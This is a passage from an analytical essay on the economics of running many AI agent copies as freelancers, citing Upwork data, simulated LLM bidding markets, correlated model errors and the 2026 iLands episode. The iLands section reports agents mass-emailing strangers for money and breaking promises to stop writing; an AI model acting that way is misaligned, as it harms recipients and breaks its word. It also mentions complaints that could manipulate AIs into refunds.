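There is some evidence that clients now pay more attention to price. Siddiq and Zhang (2026), in *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization*, followed 49,610 Upwork freelancers through 2.26 million contracts between January 2021 and March 2026. For each quarter, they predicted how many contracts each freelancer would get, based on the freelancer's self-description, credentials, reputation on the site and hourly rate. They repeated the prediction with all 16 combinations of these four factors to work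 out how much each contributed. Then they compared fields where AI can do much of the work, such as translation, with fields where it can do little, such as music production.

After ChatGPT appeared, the contribution of price rose by about 1.1 percent in the most exposed fields relative to unexposed ones, while the other three together fell by 7.8 percent. In the last four quarters, the rise was 1.8 percent and the fall 10.1 percent. These contributions can be positive or negative, so a rise in the average doesn't necessarily mean that clients gave price more weight. In a second test, which is easier to interpret, the more expensive half of freelancers by hourly rate lost 7.9 percent more demand than the cheaper half in exposed fields in the last four quarters. Over the whole period after ChatGPT, the difference was 3.2 percent, too small to distinguish from chance.

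Siddiq and Zhang interpret this as a sign that clients see freelancers in these fields as more interchangeable. If they are right, a farm's new accounts would be hurt less by their lack of reputation but would have to compete harder on price. The study doesn't measure how prices respond to extra sellers. It uses the hourly rates that freelancers advertised in March 2026, not what clients paid, and it has no data on proposals.

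AI sellers did drive prices down in a simulated gig market. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (Chiu, Zhang and van der Schaar, 2025) describes a simulation in which language models bid for jobs, gain reputations and can skip a round to train. When bids were secret, the average winning price late in the runs was 71 percent of the client's budget. When agents could see the previous round's winning prices, it was 61 percent, even though they could not communicate. On a $200 job that costs $40 to do, this would cut the seller's margin from $102 to $82.

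Undercutting can still be profitable for the seller who does it. In one test, GPT-OSS-120B earned the most, $727. It won 93 percent of its bids at an average of 55 percent of the budget. GPT-5 charged 74 percent of the budget, won 59 percent of its bids and earned $703. A farm could stop its own copies from undercutting each other, but it would have no control over a rival's copies.

### One fault in many contracts

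Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, and different models also share many. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models often agree when they are wrong, especially if they are accurate, come from the same developer or share a base architecture. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of the questions, less than the best single model's 90.5 percent, even though at least one model was right on 98.4 percent. These were multiple-choice questions, where one wrong option can be especially tempting, so the figures don't carry over directly to freelance work.

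A shared fault can leave a farm's average income unchanged but make it less steady. Suppose a farm completes 1,000 jobs a month at $200 each, and 5 percent fail. If the failures are independent, the farm refunds about 50 clients a month and almost never more than 70. If they all come from one fault that appears one month in 20, it refunds nobody for 19 months and then owes $200,000. The average is the same, but an operator that has already spent its earnings on more copies may be unable to pay for computing in the bad month. The accounts would also get their bad reviews at the same time, leaving the operator without an account in good standing with clients.

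Faults shared by copies of one model can reduce their average income if clients hire a second seller to check the first. For example, a client might pay a second freelancer to check a translation. If both freelancers are copies of the same model, the second will probably miss the first one's mistakes, and a client who notices has little reason to buy another check. Exploitable weaknesses are worse, because a client who discovers one can use it on every account in the farm. A certain kind of complaint might, for instance, reliably persuade the AI to refund good work.

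Having identical copies does make faults easier to correct. Once the operator finds a fault, it can often change the instructions for all the copies at once, while a manager with 50 human freelancers would have to retrain each of them.

### The iLands emails

In September 2026, a very large number of AI agents looked for work at once, and people outside the AI industry saw the results. iLands is a platform where users create AI agents with names, memories and a limited computing allowance. The agents can do paid work to add to the allowance, which the company counts in its own "tokens".

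Smith (2026), a freelance writer, posted a screenshot in which Kaixin Tang, the founder of iLands, explained its token system. About 1,000 tokens correspond to $1 of computing. New agents start with 3,000 to 10,000 tokens and spend about 230 a day. An agent that runs out enters "Deep Rest", from which it can recover. At the time, 173 of more than 27,000 agents were in Deep Rest, and the company was paying much of the cost itself.

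At that rate, an average agent costs 23 cents a day to run, and one $20 sale would pay for almost three months. But 27,000 agents cost about $6,200 a day, so they would need about 310 $20 sales a day. The site showed more than 70,000 active agents on September 16, according to a report by Antipov (2026) for the Russian news site SecurityLab.

Many of the agents looked for customers by emailing strangers. Tedium's *The Worst Spam Emails* (2026), also by Smith, describes more than a dozen pitches in three days, most offering research for around $25. One agent, "Leo Ashford", began its pitch by correcting a mistake on Smith's website. *AI Agent Platform Reinvents Spam, Floods Inboxes Worldwide* (Koebler and Maiberg, 2026) lists offers to fact-check an article for $20, report small errors in out-of-print maps, watch public surveillance cameras and explain what an AI agent is. *An "AI Agent" is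 begging us to buy their D&D module* (Codega, 2026) describes an agent called Valdris that asked a games news site to advertise its five-page adventure.

Jeff Sebo, a New York University professor who studies AI consciousness, told Koebler and Maiberg that he had received about 40 emails from iLands agents in a week. Some came within half an hour of each other. Nearly all opened with a reference to his research, and most asked for money, as a donation or as payment for work.

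Few of the agents seem to have sold anything. *AI Has Learned to Panhandle* (Tangermann, 2026) quotes an agent called Yun that had been trying for two weeks to earn its first $20 outside the platform. Its listing had received no orders in 26 days. Another agent offered journalists a story titled "AI agents are selling; almost nobody's buying". These complaints come from agents that were asking for money or attention, and none of the reports gives total sales on the platform.

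Tang apologized to Sebo and said a review had found no instruction from the platform and no person organizing the emails. The company added an unsubscribe link and, Tang said, was still reviewing limits on how often agents could write, ways to stop several of them from contacting the same person, and controls for people who wanted no more contact. Antipov reports that some agents promised not to write again unless they got a reply, but then did. One agent tried to register on the social network Mastodon 19 times.

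The agents kept looking for work. On October 12, an agent called favour_ilands (2026) published *I checked the "AI agents are spamming inboxes" story at the source*, a fact-check of Smith's article. The agent pointed out that the article gave several different counts of the emails, and ended by offering to check other claims for readers. It presented this offer as more considerate than emailing strangers, because people had chosen to read the site.

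The emails show how copies can get in each other's way even when each one behaves normally. A professor might be interested in one polite offer, but each additional email is less welcome, and the fortieth in a week is a nuisance. The agents also shared a reputation, since recipients could recognize the iLands address. The new link let people unsubscribe from one sender or from all iLands emails, so a single annoying agent could lose a possible customer for tens of thousands of others.

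Better writing would not have solved this, because several iLands agents had settled on much the same product. Leo Ashford, Razzlo and favour_ilands all sold research with carefully checked sources. The maker of DB Pro, a database tool, heard from two iLands agents after a single post. One of them, Razzlo, offered a $20 report on competing products and their users' complaints, and the maker could not fault the targeting.

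The episode is much weaker evidence about a capable AI farm. The agents belonged to many different users, so nobody had both the power and a reason to make them take turns. They wrote to people who had not asked for help, often to sell things that nobody wanted, whereas clients on a freelance platform have already described a job and set a budget. An average of 23 cents of computing a day doesn't buy much work. The emails also can't be used to estimate the scaling ratio, because a single agent may have earned nothing anyway, which would leave no income to scale.

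A count of AI services that other programs can pay to use also suggests that there are too many sellers. AgentMarketIndex's *How AI agent services make money* (2026) found 96,056 services with some measured use on December 2. Their calls over 30 days, multiplied by advertised prices, came to $74,931, or about 78 cents per service. Actual income may differ from this estimate, and some services may earn far more than the average. Many of the services are also automated tools that charge a few cents per call, not freelancers.

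### How the ratio could rise above 1

A farm with one operator could avoid most of what went wrong at iLands. It could keep a shared list of clients and send one bid to each job, from the copy with the best record in that kind of work. It might then do better than the same number of separate sellers, and for a time its scaling ratio could exceed 1.

Shared learning is the clearest way this could happen. In the simulation by Ahmed and colleagues, a new seller spent about $290 in application fees to discover that a low bid doesn't put clients off. Suppose an account that already knew this would net $1,000 in its first year, while a seller that had to learn it would net $710. Ten accounts that share the lesson pay for it once and net $9,710, which is 1.37 times the $7,100 expected from multiplying one seller's income by ten. If crowding cut the accounts' income by a fifth before the $290 was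 subtracted, the ratio would still be 1.09. In the second year, neither the single seller nor the ten accounts have to pay for the lesson again, so sharing it no longer helps, but any crowding still reduces the accounts' income.

A seller with more accounts also learns faster. In the experiment by Ahmed and colleagues, a discount roughly doubled the share of a newcomer's applications that clients opened. By the usual statistical standards, a seller would need about 900 applications to detect that difference reliably. If each account sent 100 applications a month, this would take nine months with one account and less than a month with ten.

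Specialization could also help. In the artificial market of Chiu and colleagues, a few sellers with the best reputations won most of the work when sellers could take many jobs at once. With only one kind of job, the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 if everyone gets the same, was 0.70. It fell to 0.24 with 64 kinds of job, each with its own reputation score. This suggests that varied work leaves room for more successful sellers. However, the simulated sellers in that test acted at random, and a real farm's copies would all start with the same strengths.

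Chiu and colleagues also tried instructions that made agents assess their own abilities, consider their rivals and plan ahead. In markets of 16 agents, all using GPT-5, an agent with these instructions won 14.3 percent of the market on average, compared with 9.7 percent for one told only to reason step by step. When a cheap kind of work became valuable, agents with the new instructions moved 12.5 percentage points of their bidding to it, while another standard type of agent moved only 3.6. But market shares add up to 100 percent, so a farm gains from such skill only when its copies take work from outsiders, who can write similar instructions.

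A very large farm might even raise prices. If it controlled nearly every good bid in some niche, its copies could all ask for more, which a single seller could not do without losing the job. The higher prices would last only until others noticed and brought in their own AI, so this would work best in niches where outsiders could not easily match the farm's quality.

Working at all hours, an often-mentioned advantage of AI labor, raises the income of one AI account by as large a factor as that of a thousand, because a single copy can also work around the clock. It therefore does less than it seems to for the ratio between the two incomes. Extra copies help when 30 clients need an answer in the same minute.

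Those copies don't need separate accounts, though. In the example of the $290 lesson, one account run by ten copies would also net $9,710 if it could find as much fixed-price work as ten accounts.
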